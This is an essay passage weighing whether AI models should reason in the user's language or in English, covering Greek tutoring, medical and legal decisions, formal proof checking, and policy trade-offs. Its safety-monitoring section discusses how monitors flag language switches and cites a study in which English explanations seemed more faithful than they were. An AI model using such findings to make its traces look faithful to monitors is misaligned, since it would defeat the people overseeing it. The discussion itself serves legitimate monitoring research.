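A pupil learning to solve equations needs to read the steps in Greek, but the model can reason in English and then write a worked solution in Greek as its answer. For teaching, the solution has to be correct and clear, and it matters less whether the model used the same steps to find the result. Pupils also have difficulty catching errors. Palod and colleagues' participants, who couldn't solve most of the problems themselves, rejected about as many wrong answers as they would have by tossing a coin. Accuracy should therefore come first, unless reasoning in Greek barely reduces it, as may be true for easy school problems.

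#### Medical and legal decisions

A doctor or a benefits officer has the knowledge to act on a trace, and an undetected error may do so much harm that reading time hardly matters. Readable reasoning is therefore essential, but the model doesn't have to reason in Greek to provide it. If a model is right 99% of the time in English and 94% in Greek, the professional would have to catch about 83% of the Greek errors to match the English accuracy. It is safer to provide a tested translation of the English trace and an independent check, such as a dosage table or the text of the law.

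A second run in Greek can serve as another check. In the invented example of 250 paired questions, the free run got 40 wrong, and the Greek run got 12 of those right. Comparing the two runs' answers would flag all 12, or 30% of the errors, before anyone read a trace. It would also flag 30 questions that the free run had answered correctly.

The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on AI. Before choosing a target language, an agency should ask a lawyer whether the explanation has to be in the person's own language. The right is to an explanation of the decision rather than of the model's reasoning, so an official could write a Greek explanation after reading an English trace. A fluent Greek trace might still fall short if it left out a factor that influenced the result or what the official did with the model's answer.

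#### Mathematics with a formal proof checker

A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. If a model writes its proof in the checker's language, no one has to read the trace to find errors, so the developer should let the model reason in whatever language works best. But the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the user's question, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A Greek mathematician therefore still needs to read the formal statement, or a careful Greek version of it.

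Most mathematical traces are ordinary prose, which a proof checker can't process. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts them into explicit claims, checks some claims with fixed rules and has language models audit others. It then uses the reported errors to repair the reasoning. This method outperformed prompting-only methods on AIME 2025 and two other benchmarks. Because language models do part of the checking, passing is weaker evidence than a formal proof, and a user with a lot at stake would still want to read the reasoning.

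#### Safety monitoring by a team that reads English

A model that reasons in English about Greek questions already suits this team. Forcing it to reason in Greek would reduce accuracy and make the monitors' work harder. If the team flags unexpected language switches, as Emmons and colleagues recommend, it should define "unexpected" as a departure from the model's usual behaviour. Otherwise every English trace for a Greek question would raise an alarm. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when misbehaviour is rare. If one trace in 10,000 shows misbehaviour and monitors wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will look through about 100 false alarms for each real case.

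An English explanation can also look more convincing than it should. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model judged how pairs of sentences were related and cited the words that supported its verdict. When it explained Bengali examples in English instead of Bengali, the overlap between the cited words and those people considered important rose from 0.375 to 0.507. But when it switched to English for Hindi examples, a measure of how much the verdict depended on the cited words fell from 0.719 to 0.461. These were explanations rather than reasoning traces, and the pattern didn't hold for Chinese, where both measures fell. Still, a monitoring team shouldn't take clear English as a sign of faithful reasoning.

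If Greek users and English-speaking monitors both need to read the same trace, the monitors should get the original and the users a translation. Monitors look for odd phrases and sudden changes, which a translator may remove, while the users mainly need the steps of the calculation.

### A minimum standard or a free choice

Supporters of a minimum standard for traces in the user's language can argue that the choice to check an answer belongs to the user. An English speaker can inspect the working whenever an answer looks odd, while a Greek speaker using the same service can't. A translation makes her depend on a second system whose omissions she can't see. Developers can also reduce the loss of accuracy, and a minimum standard gives them a reason to try. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 examples per language in Japanese, Thai and Telugu, which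 made it reason in the requested language more often, although its accuracy still fell. In the Greek fine-tuning study, the remaining difference between Greek and English traces was too small to detect.

One argument for letting the model choose its reasoning language is that several studies have measured a loss of accuracy from reasoning in the user's language, but none seems to have measured how many more errors people catch as a result. A wrong answer can harm any user, while a readable trace helps only those who read it and notice the mistake. Requiring the user's language also prevents useful exceptions, such as reasoning in Japanese about an English question on Japanese food when that gives a better answer.

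A model free to reason in any language must still answer in the user's language. Models don't always do this. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B answered every Chinese question in Chinese but only 64% of Swahili questions in Swahili.

On the present evidence, the better default is to let the model choose its reasoning language and to provide a tested translation on request. This keeps the accuracy that researchers have measured and gives the parent something to read. Reasoning in the user's language should take priority when the user is the only person who can catch an error, no translator has passed the tests for her language, and the measured loss of accuracy is small. A direct experiment could change this default if it showed that readers catch far more errors in traces a model wrote in their language than in translated ones. The minimum standard would then have the stronger case,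 even if it noticeably reduced accuracy.

Both options work less well for languages with little training text. Models often lose a great deal of accuracy when they reason in Swahili or Telugu, and translators are also more likely to make mistakes in those languages. If neither the native trace nor the translation passes its tests, the service shouldn't present the trace as a way to check the answer, and should direct users to a person or a reference instead.
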